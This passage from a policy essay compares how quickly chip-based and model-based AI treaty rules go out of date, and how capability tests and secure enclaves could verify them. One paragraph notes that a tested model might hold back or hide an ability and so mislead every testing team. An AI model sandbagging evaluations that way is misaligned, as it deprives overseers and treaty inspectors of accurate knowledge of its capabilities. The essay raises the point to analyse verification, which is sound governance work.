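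A rule can also survive for a long time because nobody has reviewed it. The bureau's 2023 notice removed controls on technical data about four manufacturing processes, which had been on the Wassenaar list in the same form since 1996. By 2023, makers of golf clubs and cars were using these processes. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to measure how well a rule has lasted. The EU's training threshold was not revised in its first years, but that didn't show that it still worked.

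### How fast each kind of rule goes out of date

A better comparison is how quickly the world moves away from a fixed number. The table shows how long a hundredfold change takes, using the earlier formula for thresholds.

| What changes | Yearly factor | Time for a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Computation a dollar buys, on the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite | 1.3 | 18 years |
| American supercomputer limit, 2006–2023 | 1.3 | 17 years |
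| American supercomputer limit, 1993–2002 | 2.4 | 5 years |
| Efficiency of training methods, low estimate | 3 | 4 years |
| Efficiency of training methods, middle estimate | 10 | 2 years |
| Efficiency of training methods, high estimate | 60 | 1 year |

On these figures, rules about chips would last longer than rules about models, as defenders of chip-based rules claim. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 30% a year, the same capacity would cost $5,000 in 2043, and the draft treaty's limit on undeclared clusters would apply to ordinary home computers. The limit on training would become a hundred times weaker in one to four years. Automated research would probably widen the gap, because AI can test a new training method much faster than anyone can build a new factory.

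Rules about chips may not last longer than rules about models. In the 1990s, the supercomputer limit rose almost as fast as the low estimate for improvement in training methods, though part of the rise came from lobbying and policy. If chips improved as fast as that limit rose, a limit set in H100-equivalents would last about five years instead of eighteen.

### Lasting rules and relevant rules

Inspectors can keep verifying a limit on chips accurately even as the number of chips becomes a worse measure of danger. Suppose a treaty fixes a country's stock at a million H100-equivalents, and inspectors confirm every year that all of them are in the right place. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, then after two years the country could use the same chips to train far more capable models, which would have taken a hundred million H100-equivalents at the start.

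A chip's location also reveals less than it used to, because a company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. Tang and Tran see American policy moving from controlling shipments to controlling how people use chips, and the January rule already requires exporters to list certain foreign customers who would use the chips remotely. Records of customers and their work need much more upkeep than a registry, and whoever checks them again faces the difficulty of deciding which work is dangerous.

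A rule about what models can do avoids this. A ban on any model able to automate AI research would apply whether training the model took 10^26 FLOP or 10^22. It would also cover models that became capable through longer reasoning or better software. Negotiators would not have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress.

Tests cannot easily prove that a model is unable to do research. A model that completes a research project clearly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools, or the model may have held back. As with layers of verification, more tests help only if their errors are independent, and a model that hid the ability could mislead every team of testers. An owner might also train the ability into the model after the tests.

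*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Methods for studying a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince another party. The board considers computing power one of the most promising things to check instead, for much the same reasons that defenders of chip-based checks give. But when experts estimated the effort needed for hardware checks between states, their answers ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

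Rival states would need a way to test a model without taking a copy. The board describes a secure enclave for this. Both sides first review the testing software, then one supplies a secret model and the other supplies secret questions, and each learns only the result. Some states could probably break into current enclaves. The two sides could also build and guard a neutral data centre together, which would take longer but rely less on the security of any one chip.

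But inspectors can test only the models they know about. A model's weights fit on a portable drive, so a state could declare a weak model and hide a stronger one. To find the hidden model, inspectors would have to look for the chips used to train or run it. A rule about model capabilities therefore needs a rule about chips to support it.

Tests could be more useful for updating compute thresholds than for replacing them. A treaty body could regularly test declared models trained with different amounts of compute. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could do what had taken 10^24 a year earlier, inspectors would have direct evidence that methods had improved tenfold, and could lower the threshold. Tests suit this purpose because they are good at showing what a model can do. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify restrictions on research includes a related idea, which is to have inspectors test models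 for gains in ability that the developer's declared work cannot explain.

Such tests would measure progress only among participating developers. If research restrictions worked in declared laboratories but a secret project continued, the declared models would barely improve, so the treaty body would leave the threshold unchanged while the secret project's methods got better.
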